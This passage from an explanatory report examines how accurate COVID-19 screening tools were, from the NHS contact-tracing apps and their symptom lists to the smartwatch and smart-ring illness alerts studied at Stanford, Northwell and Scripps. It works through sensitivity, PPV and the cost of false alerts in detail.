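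Honest reports of ordinary illnesses were probably a bigger problem than pranks. Christophe Fraser, the epidemiologist who led the Oxford team behind the simulations, gave figures from the trial to the public inquiry into the pandemic in *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser* (2025). More than 54,000 people downloaded the app. Between 6 and 28 May, 1,524 people reported symptoms and 1,188 contacts received alerts. On average, about 0.12% of users reported symptoms per day, which is between the lower two rates of false reports in the simulation.

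Over the same period, conventional contact tracing received 160 cases from the island. Even if all 160 people had also reported symptoms in the app, they would account for only about one report in ten. The true share of reports that came from infected people could be higher, because most residents could not get a test until 18 May, but nobody seems to have measured it. To Fraser's knowledge, no member of the app team had access to the data the app generated.

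Without test results, Levy's fallback for mistaken reports was to monitor the contacts for symptoms. If too few developed them within a few days, the system could classify the first person as probably uninfected and tell the contacts to stop isolating. Option 4 in the simulation uses the same idea. But most contacts of an infected person do not catch the virus, so a lack of symptoms among them is weak evidence of a false report. In later data from the successor app, an infected user had an average of 4.4 alerted contacts, about 6% of whom later reported a positive test. If those infections were independent, about 76% of such groups (0.94^4.4) would contain nobody who reported a positive test. Five days is also a short wait, because symptoms take an average of six days to appear in Hinch and colleagues' own model. They acknowledged that the method would need a proper statistical model to be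 safe.

Fraser reports that the island had one of England's fastest-growing epidemics just before the trial and one of its lowest reproduction numbers just after. However, the app was part of a wider test-and-trace programme, and he accepts that the effect of one intervention in one small place is difficult to prove. He concludes that a national app should be linked to laboratory testing and should not trace contacts on the basis of self-reported symptoms.

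### The successor app and its symptom checker

In June 2020, the government abandoned the first app for one built on a system from Google and Apple that kept contact records on users' phones. Fraser lists several likely reasons, including privacy and trouble with iPhones, but not false alerts. But the new design also ended alerts triggered by reported symptoms. Levy had warned that, without a central server to spot suspicious patterns, alerts would have to depend on an authenticated test result. The new app launched across England and Wales on 24 September 2020. The NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020) explains that the app scored contacts only after a user had tested positive and agreed to share its data.

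Symptoms still led to an isolation notice, but only for the person who reported them and their household. The UK government's *Symptoms checker* reproduces the screens from an early release of the app. Users could tick a new continuous cough, a high temperature or a new loss or change of smell or taste. Feeling hot to the touch on the chest or back counted as a high temperature, so they did not need a thermometer. Users who reported a cough and fever saw an instruction to self-isolate for seven days, along with their household, and to book a free test. Users who ticked nothing saw the message "You are unlikely to have coronavirus".

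By February 2021, users had reported symptoms more than 1.4 million times, according to the UK government's press release *NHS COVID-19 app alerts 1.7 million contacts*. The release does not give how many of those reports came from infected people. Users had also entered 3.1 million test results, of which 825,388 were positive, but they were more likely to enter a positive result than a negative one, so the proportion that were positive is not a positive predictive value (PPV).

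A trial of the new app in August and September 2020 gives a better indication, though from few results. NHS Test and Trace's *NHS COVID-19 app* (2021) lists 25 positive, 132 negative and 15 void results among people who booked a test and returned it. About 16% of the conclusive tests were positive.

### How accurate the symptom lists were

The best evidence on Britain's official three-symptom list comes from Virus Watch, a study that followed households in England and Wales. Participants kept daily symptom diaries and reported their test results. *Symptom profiles and accuracy of clinical case definitions for COVID-19* (Fragaszy, Shrotri and colleagues, 2022) analysed 9,706 illnesses with a test result, of which 973 were COVID-19. It compared the official list with a broader one that added headache, muscle aches, chills and loss of appetite.

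A US study, *Symptoms and symptom clusters associated with SARS-CoV-2 infection in community-based populations*, measured individual symptoms in 8,018 residents of one state, most of whom had felt well for the previous two weeks.

| Rule | Group | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British list | Ill people, all ages | 10% | 81% | 47% | 15% |
| Broader list | Ill people, all ages | 10% | 93% | 27% | 12% |
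| British list | Ill children under 16 | 6% | 63% | 29% | 5% |
| Fever | State residents | 4.6% | 35% | 98% | 48% |
| Cough | State residents | 4.6% | 48% | 87% | 15% |
| Loss of smell | State residents | 4.6% | 26% | 99% | 53% |

The two studies found very different specificities because they used different comparison groups. Virus Watch compared people with COVID-19 to people who had some other illness, many of whom also had a cough. The US study's comparison group was mostly healthy. Fever had a likelihood ratio of about 19 in the US study, against 1.92 in the study of patients described earlier. The higher figure applies to a random resident, and the lower one to somebody who already feels ill, which is when most people would open a symptom checker.

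For ill people in Virus Watch, the British list had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Among ill children it was about 0.9, so a child whose symptoms matched the list was slightly less likely to have COVID-19 than one whose symptoms did not. The number of infected children was small, but the finding suggests that the list was close to useless for them. Selective testing probably made the list's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low, because in September 2020 illnesses that matched the list were 4.4 times as likely to have a test result as those that did not.

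Virus Watch data also show the effect of the base rate. In December 2020 and January 2021, the official symptom list had a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 46% and a PPV of 27%. In May and June 2021, sensitivity and specificity were almost the same, at 83% and 49%, but the PPV was 3%. Finding one infection required testing four people with listed symptoms in the first period and 30 in the second. Anyone who stayed at home because of the list in June very probably had some other illness.

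The broader symptom list caught 93% of infections, but 1.67 times as many illnesses met it as met the narrower one, so a longer list does not solve the problem. Existing definitions had higher positive predictive values (36–49%) in *Performance of existing and novel surveillance case definitions for COVID-19*, a study of 185 Americans who lived with a confirmed case, largely because infection was so common among them.

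The app's message to users without listed symptoms could falsely reassure those who were infected. Such a message is only as reliable as the list's negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged people who are uninfected. In Virus Watch the NPV was 96%, but 90% of the ill people were uninfected anyway, so the list added only six percentage points. *App-based symptom tracking to optimize SARS-CoV-2 testing strategy using machine learning* (Menni and colleagues, 2020) reports a symptom model with an NPV of 87% in an American group and 75% in a British one, where one in four of the participants it cleared was infected. About a quarter of infected residents in the US state study reported no symptoms, so any symptom list would have missed them.

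Evidence4Health's *Signs and symptoms to determine if a patient presenting in primary care* (2022) summarises the latest review of the subject by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review found that no single symptom can accurately diagnose COVID-19, but that loss of smell or taste is a possible "red flag" and cough or fever may be a useful reason to test. The first app did not ask about smell or taste. It used cough and fever to warn other people before any test, which is a more demanding use than deciding whom to test.

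### Contact alerts after a positive test

*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the successor app's contact alerts from its launch to the end of 2020. About 16.5 million people used the app regularly. About 560,000 users tested positive, 72% of them agreed to have their contacts alerted, and the app sent about 1.7 million alerts. Of the people alerted, 6.02% later reported a positive test, similar to the 6.9% of close contacts found by human tracers.

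Roughly 1.6 million alerts therefore went to people who did not later report a positive test. Some of them must have been infected without taking a test, so the PPV was at least 6%, but the great majority were probably uninfected.

On the same figures, an alert based on symptoms alone would have been weak evidence of infection. If 15% of people who report symptoms are infected, as in Virus Watch, and 6% of an infected person's contacts catch the virus, the probability that a contact caught it from the reporter is about 0.9%. REACT-1 found a similar share of the whole English population infected at various times in 2020 and early 2021. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a contact alert based on a positive test was six or seven times as informative as one based on symptoms alone.

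Wymant and colleagues estimated the infections averted in two ways. The first was a model that combined the number of alerts, the share of contacts infected, the timing and how well people kept to quarantine. It gave an estimate of 284,000 cases averted (range 108,000 to 450,000). Adherence was the least certain input. In one survey only 11% of people in quarantine reported following the rules properly, while other surveys found over 80%. The researchers assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of onward transmission.

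The second method compared neighbouring areas that had similar case numbers before the launch. Areas with more app users had fewer cases afterwards, from which the researchers estimated that the app averted 594,000 cases, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. People who install such an app may also be more careful in other ways. The researchers adjusted for this but could not rule out that some of the difference remained. They considered a figure between the two methods' estimates most likely. The government's press release gave only the higher estimate, rounded to 600,000.

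On these estimates, it took between three and six alerts to avert one case. That is far fewer than the 6% might suggest, because preventing one infection can also prevent those that would have followed from it. The app's effect also depended on its alert threshold, which was set very high during the first month as a precaution. In the model, each additional percentage point of uptake reduced cases by 0.33% in that period and by 0.93% after an update that increased the number of alerts per case.

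### The Oxford team's later view

Fraser still regards the successor app as successful, but he has an interest in that conclusion because he proposed the app and helped to evaluate it. He is much more critical of the quarantine that people were asked to follow after an alert. In his statement to the inquiry, he calls quarantine the most harmful part of the test-and-trace programme and says most of the harm to individuals came from confining contacts who were not infected. He believes quarantine stopped being proportionate in the spring of 2021, as vaccination progressed.

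That summer, social contacts and infections rose together, and the app sent so many alerts that newspapers called it a "pingdemic". Fraser argues that the app worked as designed and that the advice should have been to take regular rapid tests rather than to quarantine. He also thinks infections then fell quickly partly because so many people were in quarantine.

Later analysis of seven million contacts supported the basic idea of the risk score, finding that the probability of infection rose almost in proportion to it. But duration mattered more than distance, so the rule of 15 minutes at two metres had the wrong emphasis. A brief exposure carried a risk of about 1–2% per hour. Household contacts and those that recurred over several days made up less than a quarter of all contacts but about two thirds of detected transmission. According to Fraser, a rule that took this into account could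 have cut days in quarantine by about 40%, or prevented correspondingly more infections. He had proposed in 2020 that the app be adjusted using its first weeks of data, but the government calibrated it to the existing rule.

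## Stanford's smartwatch alerts based on a personal baseline

The NHS apps could act only after somebody felt ill or tested positive. A team at Stanford University, led by the geneticist Michael Snyder, wanted to warn infected people sooner, using smartwatches that many already owned. As Armitage reports in *Smartwatch can detect early signs of illness* (2020), the team began with a pilot study of more than 5,000 people, of whom 32 had confirmed COVID-19. Resting heart rate rose during the infection in 26 of the 32. An early algorithm, run on stored data, flagged 63% of infections before or as symptoms appeared. The team's next algorithm, NightSignal, sent results to wearers every day.

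### From a night's heart rate to a red alert

Alavi and colleagues designed NightSignal to use little computing power and to work on both Fitbits and Apple Watches. It looks only at the night, because exercise and stress disturb heart rate less then than during the day. Each morning it goes through these steps:

1. It averages the heart-rate readings taken between midnight and 7 a.m. while the watch was counting no steps.
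2. If one night is missing, it fills the gap with the average of the nights before and after. It does not fill longer gaps.
3. It finds the median of all the wearer's nightly averages so far. This running median is the personal baseline.
4. It checks whether the latest night was less than 3 beats per minute above the baseline, exactly 3 above, or 4 or more above.
5. It feeds that answer into a state machine, which sets the colour of the day's alert.

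A state machine is a set of conditions with fixed rules for moving between them. NightSignal's has three green states, two yellow and one red. Every wearer starts in a green state, and each night's reading can move them to another. The current state depends on recent nights, so the same reading can have different results for two wearers. Someone with a baseline of 58 who averages 63 for a single night gets no red alert. A second such night can trigger one, 31 hours after the first night began. The app showed participants only red and green.

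A median works well as a baseline because a few feverish nights barely change it once it is calculated from months of data. The system began sending alerts after seven nights, by which time the median was close to its three-month value for just over 80% of participants. The team's two other algorithms needed about a month of readings and ran only on Fitbits.

### One baseline per wearer, one threshold for all

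A personal baseline accounts for differences in resting heart rate between healthy people, which are too large for any fixed limit to work. Separate limits by sex or age would still miss most of these differences. Quer, Gouda and colleagues (2020) found in *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate and its associations* that sex, age, body-mass index and sleep together explained no more than 10% of the variation between people.

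Soltani, Viswanath and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling on Assessments of Statistical Power*, measured the benefit of comparing people with themselves. They compared weekend and weekday heart rates in 46,217 smart ring wearers. Pairing each person's weekend and weekday readings, instead of mixing readings from different people, cut the number of pairs needed to detect a difference by a factor of 40.

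NightSignal adjusts the baseline to the wearer but uses the same threshold for everyone. In the data of Quer and colleagues, a typical person's daily heart rate had a standard deviation of about 3 beats per minute. Women of childbearing age and people with a high body-mass index varied more, and people over 60 varied least, so a rise of 3 beats is routine for some wearers and unusual for others. If nightly heart rates followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, about 16% of nights would be at least 3 beats above the median. Two such nights in a row would occur about 2.5% of the time if nights were independent. Uninfected people in the Stanford study had red alerts on 12.3% of days, which suggests that nights with a raised heart rate tend to follow one another, that some wearers vary far more than average, or both.

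The baseline can also lag behind seasonal changes in heart rate. Average resting heart rate in the same data was about 2 beats per minute higher in early January than in late July. A median built up over the summer would be too low by winter, and the seasonal rise would take up much of the 3-beat margin before anyone fell ill. Red alerts in the Stanford study were 1.4 times as common over the winter holidays, although the team suspected that stress, alcohol and travel were the cause.

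Comparing heart rate with a personal baseline cannot identify the cause of a rise. Altini and Plews (2021), in *What Is behind Changes in Resting Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability?*, analysed nine million morning measurements from 28,175 users of a phone app. Heart rate rose by 6% both after heavy drinking and during sickness. At the users' average of 57 beats a minute, that is a rise of 3.4 beats, right at NightSignal's threshold. Heart rate variability would not easily have distinguished the two either, since it fell by 12% after drinking and 10% during sickness. Hard training and the menstrual cycle each changed heart rate by less than 2%, which is too little to trigger an alert alone but could add to a rise from another cause.

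Requiring a raised heart rate on two nights filters out a single late party, but two late nights in a weekend could still trigger an alert. Soltani and colleagues found that, in the quarter of ring wearers with the largest weekend effect, heart rate was a median of 3.2 beats per minute higher on Friday and Saturday nights than on other nights. Some people could plausibly get a red alert most Sundays.

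### The study and its headline result

Between November 2020 and July 2021, the Stanford team enrolled 3,318 adults through social media, news coverage and earlier studies. Of these, 2,155 had wearable data and 2,117 received daily alerts. Although 278 people reported a positive COVID-19 test, only 84 had enough watch data from around the time of infection for the analysis.

Fifty of the 84 infected participants had tested positive before they enrolled, so the researchers ran the algorithm on their stored data. At most, the other 34 could have received a warning while it was still useful. Alavi and colleagues found similar results in the two groups, which is some reassurance that using stored data did not inflate the system's measured performance.

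Of the 84 infected people, 67 had a red alert at or before the start of symptoms, or at or before diagnosis if they had no symptoms. This included 53 of the 66 people with symptoms and 14 of the 18 without. The study's headline sensitivity is therefore 80%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 87%. Five more people had alerts only after their symptoms began, and eight people with symptoms had none in the six weeks around onset. Some had unstable baselines or only a small rise in heart rate. Others were missing data from some nights, a particular problem with Apple Watches, which people often charge while they sleep.

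The alerts came a median of 3 days before symptoms. In the model cited by Natarajan and colleagues, transmission becomes possible 2.3 days before symptoms, so a wearer who isolated at once could in principle avoid infecting anyone.

On days counted as uninfected, the system gave 87,124 green and 12,186 red alerts, a specificity of 87.7%. Many of those days came from people who had never taken a test. Some of their red alerts may have been caused by unnoticed infections, which would make the true specificity a little higher. However, the researchers appear to have chosen the 3-beat threshold partly using data from the same participants, and thresholds chosen this way often perform less well on new people.

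An earlier version of the study, *Real-time Alerting System for COVID-19 Using Wearable Data* (Alavi, Bogu and colleagues, 2021), reported alerts for 53 of 68 infected people and a specificity of 86.9%, so the main figures changed little as cases were added. They also compare well with the pooled sensitivity of 79.5% and pooled specificity of 76.8% for COVID-19 detection in a 2024 meta-analysis, *Real-World Accuracy of Wearable Activity Trackers for Detecting Medical Conditions*.

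### Three weeks for infected people, one day for everyone else

The sensitivity of 80% and the false-alert rate of 12.3% cover different periods, so dividing them gives an unreliable likelihood ratio. The result, 6.5, would make a red alert fairly informative. An infected person counted as detected after any red alert in a 21-day window, whereas the false-alert rate is the share of single days with an alert. A fair comparison needs the share of uninfected people who had at least one alert in 21 days.

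Infected people averaged 3.42 alert days per 21-day window, compared with 1.30 for people who tested negative and 1.09 for untested people. If false alerts occurred independently and at the same rate for everyone, the share of people with at least one would be roughly 1 − e^(−1.09), or 66%, in the untested group and 1 − e^(−1.30), or 73%, among those who tested negative. With a sensitivity of 80%, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.1 to 1.2.

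In practice, these shares are lower because false alerts cluster. The annotated runs of alerts lasted 3.5 days on average for people who tested negative and 3.7 days for untested people. If all false alerts came in runs of that length, starting at random, about 28–34% of uninfected people would have an alert in the window. This may overstate how much each person's alerts cluster, because the averages leave out single-day alerts. Differences between wearers in how often they get false alerts would lower the shares further.

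The reported averages also conflict with a rate of 12.3% red days among uninfected people, which would give each person about 2.6 alerts in 21 days, at least twice those averages. The table shows how much the results depend on which figure is right. All the likelihood ratios use the 80% sensitivity.

| Source of the false-alert rate | Alerts in 21 days | People with at least one, if independent | Likelihood ratio | People with at least one, if in runs | Likelihood ratio |
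|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for untested people | 1.09 | 66% | 1.2 | 28% | 2.8 |
| Average for people who tested negative | 1.30 | 73% | 1.1 | 34% | 2.3 |
| Share of all uninfected days | 2.6 | 92% | 0.9 | 55% | 1.4 |

Missing nights could explain the whole gap. If watches recorded only 9 to 11 nights in a typical window, a daily rate of 12.3% would produce the reported averages. The averages may also include people with no watch data, because the tested-negative and untested groups total 3,038 people and only 2,155 people had wearable data. The gap could also arise if people who wore their watches longest, and so contributed the most days, had more alerts than average.

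The article does not explain why the two figures differ, so readers can conclude only that the figures use different denominators or averaging methods. Neither figure gives the share of uninfected people who had an alert. The team released the raw heart-rate data, so other researchers could calculate that share directly.

Chance also inflates the sensitivity, because an infected person can have an alert for an unrelated reason during the same three weeks. One participant without symptoms had a first alert 19 days before testing positive, which is early for the infection to have caused it. If a share b of people would have had an alert anyway, and the two causes are independent, the infection triggered an alert in a fraction (0.80 − b)/(1 − b) of cases. That is 71% when b is 30% and 33% when b is 70%.

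Even so, the alerts were associated with infection. Infected people had about three times as many alerts as uninfected people on the reported averages, and their annotated runs of alerts lasted 6.2 days, compared with 3.5 for people who tested negative. Runs were most concentrated between 4 days before symptoms and 11 days after, as one would expect if infection caused many of them, but part of that period is too late for early warning.

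Evidation, a health-data company, presents four criteria for claims that wearables can detect COVID-19. Researchers should not crop the evaluation period around the infection or leave out people who always test negative. Alavi and colleagues included such people, but measured sensitivity only in the three weeks before symptoms or diagnosis. The other two criteria are that training data should predate the test data, and that a system should distinguish COVID-19 from similar illnesses, which NightSignal cannot do.

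### What else triggered the alerts

Among people who tested negative, red alerts were most often linked to stress, intense exercise and alcohol. Participants also reported travel, time at high altitude and poor sleep. *Smartwatches alert wearers to bodily stress, including COVID-19* (Armitage, 2021) adds large meals and menstruation. Vaccination was another common trigger, with alerts peaking on the first or second night after a dose. An isolation system built on NightSignal would therefore have flagged many people because they had been vaccinated.

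Most alerts had no recorded explanation. In the earlier version of the study, Alavi and colleagues counted 4,217 runs of at least two red days. Participants annotated 678 of them (16%), and the researchers linked 51 (about 1.2%) to a COVID-19 illness. Some unexplained runs may have been infections that nobody tested for.

Some alerts that were false positives for COVID-19 pointed to another illness. One participant tested negative for COVID-19 on the fourth day of symptoms and learned on the eighth that they had a bacterial infection, *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*. The alerts stopped after antibiotic treatment. An alert could usefully have prompted this participant to see a doctor, but it would have been a poor reason to quarantine them for COVID-19.

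The researchers expected wearers to interpret the alerts themselves. Wearers could ignore an alert if they had just flown or been drinking, but might consider a test if they had spent a quiet evening at home. This is sensible for a private warning, but people can also catch a virus at parties and on flights, so a wearer who explains away an alert may be dismissing a real infection. An automatic isolation notice would leave no room for the wearer's judgement unless the system let people contest it.

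### The case for early warning and the ban on advice

Alavi and colleagues argued that a warning before symptoms could allow earlier isolation, testing and treatment. Skin thermometers, a common alternative, can be inaccurate. People without symptoms have little reason to take a test, but 14 of the study's 18 asymptomatic cases had an alert by the time of diagnosis. NightSignal needs little computation, so it could run on the wearer's phone and serve millions of people cheaply. The team hoped to add breathing rate, skin temperature and other signals to distinguish infections from other kinds of stress.

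When Snyder presented the earlier version of the alarm in December 2020, he said that a yellow alert meant a person should start sheltering in place, and that someone with an unexplained red alert might want to isolate and perhaps seek a test. The ethics protocol barred the NightSignal app from giving any such advice, so participants decided for themselves what to do.

This restriction kept people from acting on unproven advice, but it limited what the study could measure. In a survey of participants who had received alerts, 73% found the number of red alerts acceptable. They might have answered differently if each alert had required them to stay home for days. The study also did not test everyone after an alert, as Esmaeilpour and colleagues set out to do at Northwell, or randomise people to different kinds of alert, as Zwiers and colleagues did in COVID-RED. When the results appeared in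 November 2021, Snyder said of using the alerts to decide on testing or isolation, "We're not there yet". His team planned a clinical trial to test whether the alerts were reliable enough.

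## Alerts that ask for a test: the Northwell and Scripps studies

In their study at Northwell Health, Esmaeilpour and colleagues asked for a laboratory test after every alert, unlike the Stanford team. They enrolled 577 staff, students and faculty between January and July 2022, starting with nurses, doctors and others in direct contact with COVID-19 patients. All had received at least one vaccine dose. Eighteen people withdrew, and another 89 wore the watch too rarely for the system to produce any result. The remaining 470 completed the 16-week study.

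### From five nights of data to a request for a test

Once it had an 18-day baseline, the Northwell software measured each reading's distance from it in units of the wearer's usual variation. Unlike NightSignal, it therefore gave more weight to a rise of 3 beats per minute in someone with a steady heart rate than in someone whose rate often changed. The software required data from at least three of the latest five nights and filled the gaps by interpolation.

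It then stretched the resulting grid of 20 numbers, four for each night, into a 28-by-28-pixel image and passed it to a convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used to classify images. The network also used age, gender and body-mass index to produce a positive or negative result.

Participants heard nothing after a negative result. After a positive one, they received a request for a test an hour after the daily symptom questionnaire, so that the request would not influence their answers. The test checked for the COVID-19 virus, influenza, common-cold viruses and several other infections. It was free, and participants received $25 for each trip to the laboratory. Those who completed at least 80% of their tests also entered a draw for a $500 gift card.

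### What a 2% false-alert rate meant

The system made 27,636 daily predictions, of which 665 were positive. Participants took a test after 512 of these alerts, and 63 of the alerts led to a confirmed respiratory infection. Participants reported another 17 infections that had not triggered an alert. The system's performance depends on which infections and which tests count:

| Infections counted | Known infections | Preceded by an alert | Detection rate | PPV of all 665 alerts |
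|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, laboratory test | 31 | 28 | 90% | 4.2% |
| COVID-19, laboratory or home test | 45 | 29 | 64% | 4.4% |
| Any respiratory virus, laboratory test | 66 | 62 | 94% | 9.3% |
| Any respiratory virus, laboratory or home test | 80 | 63 | 79% | 9.5% |

More than 90% of the alerts were false, even though the false-alert rate was about 2% per day, because almost all of the predictions were for uninfected people. Two per cent of more than 27,000 predictions is roughly 600 false alerts, while participants had 80 known infections. At that false-alert rate, even a system that caught all 80 would have had a PPV of about 12%. If the system still detected the same 63 infections, the daily false-alert rate would have had to fall to about 0.2% for half of the alerts to be correct.

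Esmaeilpour and colleagues report a PPV of 4% to 10% at an infection rate of 198 cases per 100,000 people per week. They appear to have calculated that rate by dividing the 31 laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 cases by 559 participants and all 28 weeks of the study, although each person took part for only 16 weeks. Using 16 weeks instead gives about 350 COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people per week, or about 890 if all 80 respiratory infections are counted. In a population where infection was as rare as the published rate suggests, the PPV would probably be lower than reported.

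These PPVs count the 153 alerts without a test as false, which may make them too low. Among the 512 alerts that led to a test, 63 were correct, a PPV of 12.3%. If the wearers who skipped the test were infected just as often, about 19 more alerts were correct.

On the same strict count, 298 of the 470 participants (63%) had at least one false alert, and 161 had two or more. The average participant received only 59 predictions, because some nights had no usable data. At the same rate, someone who wore the watch every night for a year could expect about seven false alerts. One participant had eight false alerts in 102 predictions, and the researchers could not explain why.

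### Why the 90% detection rate is uncertain

An alert led to a laboratory test whether or not the wearer felt ill. Participants without an alert took a test only if they had another reason to, and many used home tests. Counting only laboratory tests therefore leaves out most of the known missed cases. The system had flagged one of the 14 COVID-19 infections that participants found with a home test. Esmaeilpour and colleagues suggest that uncertain dates for the home tests may partly explain this poor result. They also acknowledge that infections without symptoms could have gone unnoticed.

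The 94% detection rate for all respiratory viruses is even less reliable. A home test for COVID-19 cannot detect a common cold, and few people without an alert would have gone to a laboratory to confirm one. Of the 35 laboratory results positive for other viruses, 34 followed an alert, but that may be only because people seldom took the laboratory test for any other reason.

Some detections may also have been coincidences, as in the Stanford study. An alert counted as correct if a positive test followed within eight days. If false alerts were independent, about 15% of uninfected people would have one in any eight-day period. The study did not test a random sample of people without alerts, so its data cannot show how much more common infection was among people with alerts or provide a likelihood ratio.

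Five of the paper's eight authors worked for Google, which owns Fitbit, and Fitbit partly funded the study. The paper nevertheless reports the low PPV and the number of false alerts.

### What people reported after an alert

Participants completed a follow-up questionnaire after 569 of the alerts. The researchers assigned each of these alerts to one category:

| Reported event or test result | Alerts | Share |
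|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or another respiratory infection | 63 | 11.1% |
| Other illness or medical event | 28 | 4.9% |
| Stress | 91 | 16.0% |
| Poor sleep | 78 | 13.7% |
| Unusually intense exercise | 55 | 9.7% |
| More than two alcoholic drinks | 25 | 4.4% |
| Strong pain | 13 | 2.3% |
| More than two coffees after noon | 9 | 1.6% |
| No reason found | 207 | 36.4% |

The second category included stomach bugs, gallstones, allergies and vaccinations. According to Esmaeilpour and colleagues, wearers could easily have explained 48% of the alerts themselves (the causes from stress down to coffee in the table) and might then have decided against a test.

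However, a reported event did not necessarily cause the alert. Hospital staff in 2022 must have had many stressful days without an alert, but the follow-up questionnaire went only to people who had received one. The researchers recommend asking about such events every day, which would show whether they were more common before alerts.

Symptoms separated correct alerts from false ones much better. Of the 80 known infections, 70% came with a cough, a sore throat or a blocked or runny nose within ten days before or after the test. Only 9% of the alerts with a negative test came with a symptom in the same period. If the 70% also applied to the 63 detected infections, about 44 correct alerts and 40 false ones would have come with symptoms. The PPV of an alert with symptoms would then be about 52%.

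That would be a large improvement, but it would miss about 19 of the 63 infections. Many of the symptoms may also have started after the alert, so a system that waited for them could lose some or all of its early warning.

### A hypothetical isolation rule

Nobody at Northwell had to stay at home because of an alert. If each alert had meant five days at home, with no test to end it early, the 602 false alerts would have led to 3,010 person-days at home, or about 48 for each of the 63 infections found. Counting only the 449 alerts with a negative test, the total would have been 2,245 person-days.

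With 3,010 days of unnecessary quarantine over the 16 weeks, almost 6% of the participants would have been kept at home on an average day. At the same rate, about 4,000 of Northwell's more than 70,000 employees would be absent at any one time. A hospital would struggle to cope with that during an outbreak, when it needs its staff most. A test that gave a result within a day could have reduced the 3,010 days to about 600, although some infected people would have been released by mistake.

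### The Scripps trial: who takes a test when an app asks

Northwell's staff contacted participants who had not arranged a test, and 77% of alerts led to one. An app without such support was much less effective in a trial at Scripps Research, a biomedical institute in California. In late 2021, Quer, Coughlin and colleagues randomly assigned 450 US adults to three groups and offered everyone a Fitbit (*Feasibility of wearable sensor signals and self-reported symptoms to prompt at-home testing*, 2024). Sensor readings or reported symptoms could trigger an alert in the first group, and only reported symptoms could in the second. Both groups had a home test for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The third group had neither alerts nor tests.

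A sensor alert required two changes from the wearer's baseline. Resting heart rate had to rise by more than 1.5 standard deviations on at least one of the previous three days, and the wearer had to sleep more or move less than usual by at least 2 standard deviations. A symptom alert required at least two symptoms. Each person could receive only one alert during the trial, which limited false alerts but makes the trial a poor guide to daily use over months.

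| Reason for the alert | People alerted | Took the home test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings, first group | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| Symptoms, first group | 41 | 23 | 56% |
| Symptoms, second group | 51 | 32 | 63% |

With only 26 sensor alerts, the 95% confidence interval for the 23% runs from about 11% to 42%. The test had no regulatory approval for diagnosis, so participants knew they would not get their results for about two weeks, too late to help them decide whether to stay at home. This probably discouraged testing, but people with symptom alerts faced the same delay and still tested more than twice as often.

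Part of the difference may be due to timing. According to Medical Xpress' *Timing matters* (2024), the researchers suspected that people ignored sensor alerts because they arrived at a fixed time in the morning, when a test might be inconvenient. Symptom alerts appeared while people were using the app to report feeling ill. People may also have ignored sensor alerts because they felt well. Of the 26 people with a sensor alert, 17 never reported symptoms, and eight reported some within the following week.

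The trial provides very little evidence on whether the sensor alerts were correct, because at most six test results followed one. Across both groups, 61 people tested after an alert of any kind. Of these, 19 were positive, all for COVID-19, 24 were negative and 18 had an invalid result. Another 60 people tested without an alert, and 11 were positive.

Quer and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of their algorithm that found a PPV of 50%, far above Northwell's. In that evaluation, 10% of the people the algorithm cleared were infected, so between 10% and 50% of everyone evaluated must have been infected. That share is much higher than in an ordinary population, where the PPV would therefore be much lower.

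Some people in the trial also isolated when an alert asked them only to take a test. Of 51 people who answered a survey, 27 said they isolated when the alert arrived, without a test result, because results came two weeks later. The proportion may differ among all wearers who get a sensor alert, because the survey went only to people who had taken the test, most of those with an alert had reported symptoms, and fewer than half of the recipients replied. Even so, a system's designers cannot assume that an alert is harmless because it only asks for a test.

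### Illness alerts on sale in 2026

Consumer devices now give similar alerts without a research team or a laboratory test to follow them up. Oura, which makes a smart ring, launched its Symptom Radar feature in December 2024. Oura's *Symptom Radar* explains that the feature compares temperature, breathing, heart rate, heart rate variability and inactivity with the wearer's usual values. Each morning it reports no signs, minor signs or major signs of "strain". It is on by default for paying members. Oura advises wearers who see signs of strain to rest, and the app can pause their activity goals.

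Oura acknowledges that poor sleep, alcohol, hard training, jet lag, vaccines, pregnancy, stress and other factors can produce the same pattern as an infection. Its support page *Health Radar* (2026), updated in July, warns that wearers may get an alert when they feel fine, or feel unwell without getting one. Oura's advertising puts more emphasis on infection. The product page, also titled *Health Radar*, offers "early alerts for signs of common respiratory illnesses", but notes that the features are for general wellness only.

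Apple claims less for its version, the Vitals app, which learns typical ranges for measurements such as heart rate, breathing rate and wrist temperature. If several measurements are outside their ranges, Apple sends a notification the next morning that lists possible explanations, including medication, altitude, alcohol and illness, but doesn't identify the cause.

Neither company's descriptions of these features give the numbers a wearer would need to interpret an alert. Oura reports that it developed Symptom Radar using about 3 million tags that members had added to mark symptoms of illness, and that the feature can detect strain up to two days before a member adds such a tag. Two days is the best case, and Oura's account gives no sensitivity, specificity or PPV. Someone who was ill but added no tag could appear healthy in the data. NeurIPS's *Symptom Radar*, the summary of a talk about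 the feature at a machine-learning conference, calls the tags "subjective and inherently delayed". Apple World Today (2024) reports that Apple developed the Vitals algorithm with data from a study of heart health and physical activity.

Researchers have published error rates for other algorithms that use Oura ring data. The review *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* reports a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 63% for the COVID-19 algorithm from TemPredict, the study that led to Symptom Radar. Taken at face value, these figures give a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 and, at a base rate of 0.5%, a PPV of about 1%. Oura has since replaced that algorithm, so the current one may perform better or worse.

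A later study, *Utilizing Wearable Device Data for Syndromic Surveillance* (Kasl, Keeler Bruce and Hartogensis, 2024), had a much lower false-alert rate. According to Oura's *All resources*, its model detected half of 724 fevers reported by ring wearers, with a false-positive rate of 0.8% over 342,430 days without fever. That amounts to about 362 correct detections and 2,740 false ones, a PPV of about 12%. Such a model could still help track fever across a city, because a rise in total flags can reveal an outbreak even if most individual flags are false.

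Individual wearers may accept many false alerts if all they do in response is go to bed early. False alerts matter more when an employer receives them. Before Symptom Radar, Oura offered an earlier version of its algorithm to selected corporate clients as a workforce safety platform.

### Where the US regulator draws the line

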